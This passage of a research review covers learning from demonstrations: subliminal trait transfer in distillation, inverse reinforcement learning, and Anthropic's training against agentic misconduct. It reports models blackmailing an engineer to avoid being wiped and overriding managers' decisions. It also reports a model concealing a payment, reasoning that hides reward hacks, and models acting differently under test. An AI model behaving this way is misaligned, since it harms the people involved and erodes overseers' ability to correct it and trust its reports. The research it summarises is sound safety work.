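The argument has two gaps. It leaves open how much of the trait passes, and it covers only one tiny training step, whereas real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora examined the second gap using small networks and images of handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student, which started with the same weights, learned only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. Although it never trained on a digit, it recognised 55% of them on average, when guessing would give about 10%.

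Across all of training, 78% of the student's steps pointed at least slightly towards better digit recognition. The alignment was tiny, averaging a cosine similarity of 0.0075 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. But when Kitkana and Arora removed the aligned part of each step, the student recognised only 10% of digits, even though it matched the meaningless outputs just as well.

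### How the numbers could carry a trait

The transfer seems to rely on accidental connections inside the model, which a different model wouldn't share, rather than on a hidden meaning in the numbers. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, give an example of such a meaning: a teacher that loves cats might write more nines because cats are supposed to have nine lives. To test for this, they added random noise to a model's weights before using it as both teacher and student. If the transfer relied on learned associations, the noise should have blurred them and weakened it, but the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. Shuffling the numbers within each reply destroys the effect, as Cloud and colleagues had found.

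*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a more detailed explanation. An instruction to love cats shifts the model's activations, the values it computes internally as it processes text, in a fairly constant direction. This shift, called a steering vector, makes the model talk about cats, but it also has arbitrary effects, such as making some numbers slightly more likely in its output. After a filter removes the mentions of cats, learning to predict the remaining numbers gives the student a similar shift, so it starts to favour cats too.

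Blank and colleagues tested this process in both the teacher and the student. When they cancelled the shift in the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost nothing passed to the student. When they undid the student's shift after training, more than half of its new preference disappeared. The explanation also predicts which traits fail to pass. For four animals, adding the vector directly to the model did not change its favourite animal, and neither did training on the numbers.

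This is probably only part of the explanation. Hadley and Gultepe found a clear shift of this kind only in students whose teachers they had steered directly. Students whose teachers had a system prompt showed no such shift, even though they acquired the preference at least as well. The two research groups used different models and measured the shift differently, so the disagreement is hard to resolve.

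The signal in any one list of numbers is faint. Liu and colleagues measured how much more probable the teacher's instruction had made each list. This barely predicted the effect of a single training step on that list, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. But when they trained students on groups of similar lists for 200 steps, the correlation with the students' drift towards the trait was between 0.77 and 0.85. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) reports that demonstrations of subliminal learning usually need tens of thousands of examples, and the faintness of the signal may be why. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues found that most of the transfer depends on the rare positions where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens.

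### How robust is the effect?

Most of these experiments used LoRA, a training method that takes little compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to add to them. A setting called the rank limits how complex the correction can be. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was weak when the rank was very low or very high, and that it vanished when they trained all the weights. They therefore called the transfer an artifact of LoRA. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer in three models when they trained all the weights.

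*Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites a post on the forum LessWrong that disputes this, arguing that transfer occurs at every rank with a suitable learning rate and enough data. Negative results do seem to depend on such details. Nief and colleagues found no transfer with Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe's student models, from the same family, named the teacher's animal almost every time. Cloud and colleagues also found transfer in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's training service, whose method the company doesn't disclose.

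The two models do not strictly have to match, either. Liu and colleagues found much weaker transfer between different models, and they cite another experiment in which traits passed between model families through records of agents performing tasks.

The student's learned preference depends heavily on context. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves. The student's training examples included a system prompt that began "You are ChatGPT". When tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers, but in only 0.9% when the prompt identified it as Qwen. It had tied the preference to an incidental cue present throughout training, much as the robot arm had tied its task to the camera's viewpoint.

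The student may not pick up exactly the teacher's trait, either. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how much training raised the probability of each of 30 possible answers, using the logarithm of the probability after training divided by the probability before. Suppose the teacher's favourite is "emerald". If training raises the student's probability of answering "emerald" from 0.1% to 0.2%, the gain is log 2 ≈ 0.69. If it also raises "green" from 5% to 15%, that gain is larger, at log 3 ≈ 1.10. In 75.3% of 900 comparisons with different teachers and settings, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite, and it was often a related one.

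*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that earlier experiments used teachers that liked the animal in question, so they can't show whether the student acquired the liking or just a tendency to mention the animal. Blank and colleagues mention that a student that favours cats never names the cat as its least favourite animal. This suggests a real preference, but it is only one example.

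A student model may be able to pick up a trait without a teacher. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on lists of truly random numbers and changed their stated favourite animal by leaving selected numbers out of the training. They describe the work as preliminary and don't know why it works. If the result holds up, a teacher's numbers are only one way of triggering connections that the student already has.

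### What to check in a student

Distillation can fail because the student model learns less than its output suggests, as when it copies ChatGPT's tone but not its knowledge. The student can also pick up traits that aren't apparent in the training data, as when a model trained on lists of numbers acquires its teacher's preference or malicious tendencies. When a company trains a small assistant on text from its own larger model, engineers often give the student a starting point derived from the teacher. This improves distillation but also makes hidden transfer more likely.

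The company could overestimate the assistant's knowledge by reading its answers, or its safety by reading its training text. It would do better to test the assistant directly, with questions far from the training examples and under many different system prompts. Otherwise, it could easily repeat the wolf test with the wrong prompt and conclude that nothing had passed to the assistant.

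## Can an observer work out the reasons from the behaviour alone?

A teacher's text and a record of robot commands both leave out the demonstrator's reasons. An observer could try to infer them, though the map-learning observers in Keßler and colleagues' grid never did. The main technique for inferring them is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the observer starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward that would make it sensible.

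### From behaviour to reward

Most methods begin with a guess at the reward and work out how an agent pursuing it would behave. They then adjust the guess to bring that behaviour closer to the demonstrations, and repeat. Since real demonstrators are inconsistent, many methods assume that better actions are more likely but not certain:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/λ)

Q(s, a) is now the demonstrator's expected total reward. The sum runs over all available actions b, and λ sets how noisy the choices are. Suppose λ is 1 and a demonstrator turns left rather than right at a junction 88% of the time. Since log(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2, turning left must be worth about 2 points more to it than turning right.

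Inferring a reward is useful because the reward may still apply where the recorded actions no longer work. If the latched door jams, a robot that knows the goal is the charging dock can look for another way in. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) adds that the expert's best policy may not be the best one for a robot with a different body. A robot that has inferred the reward can work out a policy that suits its own wheels or gripper.

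Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application. Barnes and colleagues used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh factors such as traffic, distance and hills. Route recommendations based on the estimate scored 16 to 24% better on a measure of route quality.

### Too many rewards fit

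In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identified the main difficulty, which is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy earns zero and is therefore optimal, including the demonstrator's. They suggested choosing a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it isn't evidence of what the demonstrator wanted.

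The noisy-choice formula rules out a reward of zero in the junction example, because an indifferent demonstrator would turn left only half the time. But the reward is still ambiguous. In a world with 20 situations and five actions, the reward has 20 × 5 = 100 unknown values, while a complete record of behaviour supplies only 20 × 4 = 80 independent probabilities, since the five in each situation must add up to 1.

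Rawat and Rust point out that one reward always fits perfectly. With λ = 1, it is

R(s, a) = log P(a | s)

This rewards the demonstrator for doing what it usually does. In the junction example, the reward is log 0.88 ≈ −0.13 for turning left and log 0.12 ≈ −2.12 for turning right, which gives the required difference of 2. If the two corridors swapped destinations, a demonstrator trying to reach the dock would start turning right. Although this reward has the form of a goal, it makes the same predictions as behaviour cloning, so it would still predict a left turn 88% of the time.

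### Four reasons for turning left

Suppose a robot always takes the left of two corridors to a loading bay. The left corridor is shorter and has a charger, while the right one has a puddle. The robot may turn left to reach the charger, avoid the puddle or save distance, or it may do so out of habit. All four explanations predict the same turn, so the observer can tell them apart only by seeing what the robot does after the charger, the puddle or the route lengths change.

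| Change | Likes the charger | Dislikes the puddle | Prefers the shorter route | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charger moves to the right corridor | Right | Left | Left | Left |
| Puddle moves to the left corridor | Left | Right | Left | Left |
| Left route becomes the longer one | Left | Left | Right | Left |

Moving the charger distinguishes a liking for it from the other three explanations. Moving the puddle does the same for the aversion, and lengthening the left route does so for the preference for a short journey. Together, the three changes distinguish every pair of explanations. De Haan and colleagues used similar logic in their experiments with a policy's inputs, but they were looking for the cues behind an action instead of the goal.

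The robot may also have several reasons at once. If the charger, the puddle and the distance each favour the left by 2 points, moving the charger changes the total from 6 to 2 + 2 − 2 = 2, and the robot still goes left. It would go left in all three tests, just as a robot acting from habit would. To tell the two robots apart, the observer would have to change two things together, which would bring the total to −2 and stop the first robot from going left.

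The robot's beliefs matter too, since it may be avoiding a puddle without knowing that it dried up yesterday. An observer that already knows the goal can sometimes infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite research on professional tennis players. The researchers assumed that the players wanted to win, and used the direction of their serves to estimate how the players thought each serve affected their chances.

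### Choosing what to watch

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an observer who knows how noisy the demonstrator's choices are can identify the reward, up to a constant, by watching the same goal pursued in two sufficiently different environments. The constant doesn't matter, because adding the same number to every reward leaves the best choice unchanged. The environments have to differ in ways that matter to the reward, so repainting the corridors would not help the observer learn about the charger.

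*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a mathematical check for whether a set of environments is varied enough for an observer to work out the reward. It also shows that an observer can sometimes learn to act optimally in a new environment even if the reward remains ambiguous.

An observer that can choose the environments for the demonstrations may need fewer of them. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) showed that an observer free to design the environments needs only a small number of experiments to learn as much about the reward as is theoretically possible. In practice, an observer usually has to choose from the environments available. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and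 colleagues, 2026) introduced an observer that picks the environment likely to reveal most about the parts of the reward it is still unsure of. With 100 small mazes to choose from, it learned as much from 20 demonstrations as an observer that took the mazes in turn learned from 100 demonstrations.

It often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any of the goals. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the squares it could reach.

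Villin and colleagues also compared several methods in simulated worlds with 20 situations and five actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations from one or more of ten training worlds. The table shows the largest shortfall in reward across 1,000 new worlds, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. The training worlds differed from one another to a similar degree in the "even" sets, while some were much more alike than others in the "uneven" sets.

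| Method | Even set | Uneven set |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning, chosen worlds | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, worlds in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Imitation, varied worlds | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behaviour cloning, one world | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, one world | 18.18 | 24.36 |

With demonstrations from only one world, inferring the reward was worse than cloning the behaviour. An inferred reward can be badly wrong about anything that wasn't tested in that world, and an agent that plans with it may confidently seek out the wrong things. In the even sets, imitation across varied worlds came close to the best result, so most of the benefit there came from variety rather than from inferring a goal. In the uneven sets, the observer needed both to infer the reward and to choose its worlds well.

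These worlds were small, and the observer knew how noisy the programmed expert's behaviour was. Villin and colleagues proved that, even in this setting, more demonstrations cannot correct errors about parts of the reward that none of the available worlds reveals, such as an aversion to fire when no world contains fire.

### A goal or a mistake?

People make systematic mistakes as well as random ones, and an observer usually doesn't know which. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer can infer without assuming anything about the demonstrator's rationality. It describes a demonstrator by its reward R and its planner p, the procedure, including any biases, that turns the reward into behaviour. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

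Consider the robot that went left in all our tests, and suppose it would do so in any test. Three explanations fit:

- It wants nothing, and its planner always turns left.
- It likes turning left, and its planner picks the most rewarding action.
- It hates turning left, and its planner picks the least rewarding action.

No further observation can separate these explanations, because they predict the same behaviour in every environment. But anyone who wants to help the robot needs to know which one is correct, because carrying it down the right corridor would make no difference to it in the first case, frustrate it in the second and help it in the third.

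Scientists often settle such ties by choosing the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this fails here. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. All three explanations are close to the minimum, because each adds very little to a description of the behaviour itself. And any explanation, including the true one, has an opposite that is almost equally simple. If −p denotes the planner that treats every reward as its negative, then

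(−p)(−R) = p(R)

so reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged.

A realistic account of a person would probably be more complicated than these explanations. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of their argument is mostly qualitative. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that it can't get these assumptions from observation alone.

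People evidently share many such assumptions, since they often agree about what others want. Ying and colleagues' treasure-hunt model, for example, included the assumption that the other character would usually take an efficient route to its goal. So Armstrong and Mindermann's result is less damaging in practice than it sounds, because observers can dismiss the idea that a person is trying to fail at everything. Ordinary cases are more troublesome. If someone resolves every morning to skip dessert and orders it every evening, it is unclear whether an assistant should treat the resolution or the dessert as the mistake.

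### Predicting an agent whose goal is known

Knowing an agent's goal is not always enough to predict what it will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, studied an agent that maximises a known score and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the setting where the observer watched it. The observer still can't see what the agent believes causes those effects. Bellot and colleagues worked out exactly which decisions the observer can rule out in a new setting.

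In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. 40% of its patients have healthy blood pressure. A works for all of those patients, and B works for half of them. The AI then moves to a clinic where another drug gives every patient healthy blood pressure.

The AI knows how the original 40% respond, but it has never seen the other 60%, who have healthy blood pressure. It might expect a treatment to work for all of them, none of them or any share in between. It could expect a success rate of anywhere from 40% to 100% for A, and from 20% to 80% for B. A's expected rate minus B's could then be anywhere from 40 − 80 = −40 to 100 − 20 = 80 percentage points, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

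If 80% of the original patients had had healthy blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the ranges would have been 80 to 100% for A and 40 to 60% for B. The AI would then certainly choose A. Past behaviour is therefore most informative when the new conditions were already common in the old setting. Watching the AI in several settings can also narrow the range. But if the observer and the AI know only that something about blood pressure will change, the observer can't rule anything out from past behaviour.

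An agent may also have learned a proxy, a goal that usually coincides with the intended one. Suppose the medical AI's proxy for success agrees with real success in at least 90% of the cases where a treatment works. The guaranteed lower limit on A's advantage then falls from −40 points to −64. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to the intended goal, it can't predict anything.

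Some beliefs remain hidden however long the observer watches. Under one definition, a decision is fair if it would have worked out equally well for the same patient had they belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues proved that an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether an AI believes its decision is fair in this sense. These limits apply to an observer who considers every internal model consistent with the behaviour. An observer who knows more about how the agent works could rule out some of those models and make better predictions.

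### Asking, and being shown

An observer can sometimes ask the demonstrator for its reasons. Asking "Would you go right if the floor were dry?" is quicker than mopping up the puddle to see what the demonstrator does. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions, and that people have changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. The observer may also misunderstand the answer. *Show or Tell?*, a paper on an experimental teaching game, reports that differences in what teacher and learner could perceive harmed explanations more than demonstrations. Demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance, however, so the two seem most useful together.

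Demonstrators can also change what they do to make their reasons clearer. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, modelled a teacher that anticipates what an observer will conclude from each possible demonstration:

P_show(j | R) ∝ P_observer(R | j)^α

Here j is a demonstration, R is the reward the teacher wants to convey, and α sets how strongly it favours informative demonstrations.

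Suppose two equally short paths lead to a goal, one across white tiles and one across orange tiles. The observer knows that white is safe but thinks orange is equally likely to be safe or harmful. Someone who is just doing the task will take either path half the time if orange is safe, and always take the white path if orange is harmful. After seeing someone take the white path, the observer should therefore put the probability that orange is safe at 0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 1/3. After seeing someone take the orange path, it can be certain that orange is safe. With α = 1, a teacher who knows that orange is safe takes the orange path with probability 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75, and with α = 2 this rises to 0.9.

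Ho and colleagues had 58 people cross a grid on which each of three tile colours was either safe or lost them points. People who were showing a partner which colours were safe spent more time on safe coloured tiles than people who were only doing the task, and often looped back over them. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the other group. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm recovered the tiles' values more accurately from the demonstrations by people who were showing a partner than from those by people who were only doing the task.

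But the researchers had constrained the algorithm so that no coloured tile could be worth more than zero. Without that constraint, it might have inferred from the looping that people liked those tiles. A demonstration meant to teach can mislead an observer that assumes it shows an efficient way to do the task.

In *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020), other people watched the demonstrations and judged which colours were safe. Their odds of being right were about 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator was showing the task rather than just doing it. Telling them that the demonstrator was trying to communicate multiplied the odds by only 1.14, so most of the benefit came from what the demonstrators did.

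All this depends on the demonstrator wanting the observer to understand. An agent that can tell when someone is watching could use that ability to mislead the observer. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes that observation doesn't change the demonstrator's policy. If an AI system behaves differently when it recognises a test, a finite number of tests may not be enough to identify its goal.

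## Does copied good conduct generalise better when the reasons are taught with it?

Whoever prepares the demonstrations can write in the reasons for a behaviour, so the observer doesn't always have to infer them. This is easy with language models, which learn from text anyway. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when the AI company Anthropic tried this after its Claude models behaved badly in some tests.

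### Resisting temptation, with and without reasons

In the tests, Claude works as an autonomous agent in a fictional organisation and comes across an unethical way to achieve its goal. In one, it reads emails showing that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. It can blackmail him or let the wipe go ahead. In the other tests, it has an incentive to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misconduct was 22%.

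Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame a gap in the model's safety training, nearly all of which consisted of conversations where it had no tools to act with. In other situations, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Its good conduct depended partly on an incidental cue, since it misbehaved much more in a sabotage test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

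Training the model on examples of the right behaviour reduced its misconduct only from 22% to 15%, even though every example involved a situation much like the tests. The researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios with similar temptations, then trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the assistant resisted.

The researchers then generated new transcripts with an extra instruction in the model's system prompt, and deleted that instruction before training. The most effective version told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, work openly within established rules and leave final decisions to humans. The assistant still resisted temptation in every transcript, but it wrote more about its ethics and values. Training on these transcripts cut misconduct to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens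 cut it to about 1%. When they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set, the results were similar, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

The two kinds of transcript differ only in how fully the assistant explains its choice. In one written without the instruction, an assistant that manages ship repairs refuses to sabotage a rival system because that would compromise its integrity. In one written with the instruction, an assistant considers altering the data used to judge its performance. It notes that this would falsify records, calls the performance measure inadequate and plans to object through the proper channels. The second assistant explains more fully what is wrong with the tempting option and what to do instead.

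### Advice on someone else's dilemma

A model trained on near copies of a test may have learned only how to pass it. Kutasov and colleagues therefore made a set of conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. In an example they picked at random, a security architect for a power grid asks about a rule that people must approve any automated defence affecting more than 10% of the network. Attackers are exploiting the delay this causes, but the rule exists because an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers. Claude declines to choose a new threshold and suggests finding out what went wrong the first time, letting software act alone when a measure is easy to reverse, and requiring human approval when it could seriously disrupt the service. Claude explains when the rule is right and when it might change.

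Training on 3 million tokens of this advice reduced misconduct as much as training on 85 million tokens of look-alike scenarios. The model trained on the advice also did better on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour, which is stronger evidence that the training generalised. Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on look-alike scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. However, the two models differ in many other ways.

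The researchers also tested which steps in preparing the advice mattered. Claude first drafted and revised a dilemma based on part of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave. It was then instructed to follow the constitution as it wrote an answer. Finally, it reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit that part better.

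Leaving out the revision of the dilemmas raised misconduct from about 1% to 2%, which is within the margin of error. Leaving out the final rewrite of the answers raised it to 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. So almost all of the benefit came from whatever the final rewrite changed, and advice about dilemmas was not enough by itself, even when the model had been told to follow the constitution while writing it.

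### Teaching the principles directly

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution before teaching them to hold conversations. Claude wrote these documents in the style of blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other ordinary text. The researchers added stories about AI systems that behave well, because a narrator can describe a character's reasons as well as its actions. Training on a large collection of these documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. These figures come from one test and a different starting model, so they aren't comparable with the 22% average. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

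Models learned the constitution better from documents than from the same information rewritten as questions and answers. The researchers suspect this is because models are used to picking up facts from documents. A conversation in which the assistant states unfamiliar facts about itself might instead teach the model that the assistant makes things up.

A model could learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. To check, the researchers compared many models trained on different amounts and kinds of documents. Models that remembered the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and used blackmail less often. This is encouraging, but more training could have improved memory and conduct separately.

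The models answered differently when asked "what does Claude think" than when asked "what do you think", and this difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently describe Claude's values without fully adopting them as its own.

### Was it the reasons?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that demonstrating good behaviour is not enough and that the model must learn why the behaviour makes sense. Their experiments clearly show that some correct examples teach much more than others. It is less clear that the reasons made the difference, because rewriting the answers could have changed several things at once. The researchers say it made the answers "higher quality". A rewritten answer might give sounder advice, mention more risks or apply the same standards more consistently across dilemmas.

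The deleted instruction is another possible explanation. As in subliminal learning, the student learned from text that the same model had written under a hidden prompt, so the prompt might have influenced the student through something other than the stated reasons. But this can't easily explain the advice results, because the first-draft answers also came from a model with a hidden instruction, and training on them barely helped.

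The examples may also have taught a habit of deliberating before acting. After training on the advice, the model considered five options in the blackmail test, rejected blackmail as manipulative and accepted the wipe as a legitimate decision by the company. Perhaps training on any orderly weighing of options would have had the same effect. Valmeekam and colleagues' maze networks did at least as well when they trained on search records from the wrong mazes as on records from the right ones, so written reasoning can help even when its content doesn't match the problem.

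Two further comparisons would help settle whether the reasons themselves matter. One would use equally polished answers that give the right decision without the reasons. The other would keep each decision but attach the reasons from a different dilemma. If the reasons matter, both sets should work worse than the original.

Some of the improvement didn't require reasons. In a separate experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to ordinary safety exercises, leaving the users' requests unchanged. The tools weren't useful for the requests, but the model's conduct in the temptation tests improved faster. Variety may also help explain why the documents and the advice worked.

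The temptation tests also count only misconduct. A model that had learned never to resist a shutdown would get a perfect score on the blackmail test, whether or not it knew why resisting was wrong. A better test of understanding would change the conditions. For example, if the order to wipe the system came from an intruder, the model should report the order to someone with authority.

Anthropic was also studying its own models with its own tests. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that other developers might get different results, and that most of their experiments used small and medium-sized models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up partly by Anthropic researchers, reports substantial progress on the original blackmail tests but also new failures. In one simulation, managers at an AI company have overruled an agent's objection to an experiment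 that would remove a model's capacity for introspection. Claude Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5, and the models told the team every time.

Anthropic had used its new training methods on all of these models. The models seem to have learned to act openly more reliably than they learned to leave the final decision to people. But GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, also intervened openly in 7 runs, so Anthropic's training may not have caused the openness. Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, partly by testing them on Opus 4.5, so these rates are little evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use.

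### Copying a safe teacher

If reasons do help, this may be because safe behaviour is unusually hard to generalise from examples. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that how to do a task safely depends on the task in a more complicated way than how to simply complete it.

They measured this with the Lipschitz constant, the most that the correct setting can change for each unit of change in the task. Suppose a learner knows the correct settings for two tasks that are 0.1 apart and must guess the setting for a task halfway between them. If the constant is 2, the correct setting is within 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 of both known settings. If the constant is 20, it could be as much as 1 away, so the examples are a much poorer guide.

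Their theory covers a simple kind of control problem, in which the state x changes according to

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + Dwₜ

Here u is the agent's action and w is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind. The task specifies how costly it is for x to be away from zero, and R sets the cost of acting. The unsafe teacher does best on average when the disturbances are random, while the safe teacher prepares for the worst disturbances possible. Under certain technical conditions, Slutzky and colleagues proved that their Lipschitz constants satisfy

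L_safe ≥ α³ / [‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)] × L_unsafe

The double bars denote the size of a matrix, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how the matrices line up. If x is a single number, α is 1. With B = R = 1 and A = 0.01, the safe teacher's constant is at least 1/(0.01 × 6) ≈ 17 times the unsafe teacher's. With A = 0.25, the formula gives 0.67, which doesn't guarantee that the safe teacher's constant is larger. The guarantee is therefore strong only when x returns almost to zero by itself at every step. But in simulations the safe teacher's constant was consistently larger, even when the technical conditions didn't hold.

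Slutzky and colleagues then trained students to imitate both kinds of teacher, on the control problem and on a simulated quadcopter that had to fly to different targets. One safe teacher avoided forbidden regions, and another could cope with a force pushing the quadcopter off course.

In the third experiment, a language model carried out tasks in software for managing customer records. The teacher was GPT-5.2, with or without a set of safety requirements in its prompt. For example, the requirements told it to inform the user before saving personal information and to give a warning if an email address was invalid. The student was a Llama model with about a billion weights.

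The table shows how far the students' outputs were from their teachers'. The scales differ between experiments, so only comparisons within an experiment are meaningful.

| Experiment | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control problem | Unsafe | 1.36 | 33.76 |
| Control problem | Safe | 2.16 | 4,018.10 |
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, avoids forbidden regions | 0.61 | 144.69 |
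| Quadcopter | Safe, copes with pushes | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Customer records | Unsafe | 15.77 | 16.93 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.48 | 25.94 |

The language model imitated both teachers about equally well on the training tasks. On new tasks, its error was 7% higher with the unsafe teacher and 57% higher with the safe one. A developer who checked only the training tasks would have missed this.

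These errors measure differences from the teacher, not accidents. A student might depart from a safe teacher in harmless ways, or copy its precautions and get the rest of the task wrong. Any complicated extra requirement might also be hard to carry over to new tasks, even one unrelated to safety. Slutzky and colleagues argue that safety requirements tend to be complicated in this way, but they tested only a few.

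In their language-model experiment, the student also had to copy good conduct without the reasons. They report that it received the task, the web pages and the earlier commands, but not the safety requirements that had guided its teacher. A requirement such as "warn the user if an email address is invalid" applies to every task, but the clicks needed to follow it vary from form to form. Stating the requirement might therefore make the safe behaviour much easier to extend to new tasks.

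Slutzky and colleagues did not test this idea, but they suggest looking for descriptions of tasks and safety that make the relationship between the two simpler. They doubt that more training on a limited set of tasks will be enough. An obvious next step would be to train the student on the requirements as well and see whether the gap on new tasks shrinks.

### Stated and operative reasons

Writing out reasons is also a behaviour that a model can copy. The reasons it writes down can differ from whatever determines what it does, as Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warned.

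Google found a clear example while developing its Gemini models. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for reward hacks, which are ways of getting a good score without properly doing the task, had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during training. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

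Suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26%. For every 100 hacks at the start, 11 would be unmentioned, and for every 126 at the end, 46 would be. Mentioned hacks would fall from 89 to 80, so anyone who counted only those would think the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change.

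This was a small run and wasn't part of any production model. It also penalised bad explanations, whereas Anthropic's experiments trained the model to imitate good ones. It therefore doesn't show that Claude's stated reasons are unconnected to how it behaves, but it does show why better explanations don't prove better conduct. Kutasov and colleagues' strongest evidence is that the model blackmailed people less often, rather than any improvement in its explanations of why blackmail is wrong.

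A model may also be able to give a reason but not act on it consistently. In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, GPT-5.5 helps a founder close a company. In one run, it reads a record of a suspicious $35,000 payment to him, then leaves the payment out of a reply to an investor and deletes it from a spreadsheet when he asks. In another, it refuses to send investors the founder's figure because that would understate what was left for them.

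As with the robot that always turned left, researchers can test a stated reason by changing the facts it refers to. If a model's stated reason for not using Kyle's affair against him is that the information is private, researchers could replace the affair with something embarrassing that Kyle has already made public. If the model then threatens him, its stated reason was accurate, but the principle it had learned was too narrow.

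### When sharing beliefs is worse than watching

Even a reason a teacher sincerely acts on may be mistaken. *Learning what they think vs. learning what they do* (Park and Puranam, 2020) simulates pairs of learners that could either share their beliefs or observe each other's actions and outcomes, with neither learner starting out better informed. The paper compares them to two managers who repeatedly choose which type of candidate to hire.

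If the managers share beliefs, each moves towards the other's estimate of how good each type is:

new estimate = (1 − φ) × own estimate + φ × colleague's estimate

If they observe each other instead, each moves towards the result that the colleague actually got:

new estimate = own estimate + φ × (colleague's result − own estimate)

In both cases, φ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly one manager learns from the other. The managers also learn from their own hires.

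Suppose type X is worth 0.9 and type Y 0.5. Anna thinks X is worth 0.2 and Y 0.7, while Ben thinks X is worth 0.6 and Y 0.5. Assume each always hires the type that seems better, luck doesn't affect the results, and φ is 0.5 for all learning. On her own, Anna would keep hiring Y. Her estimate of Y would fall towards 0.5 but stay above 0.2, so she would never find out how good X is. Park and Puranam call this a self-confirming biased belief.

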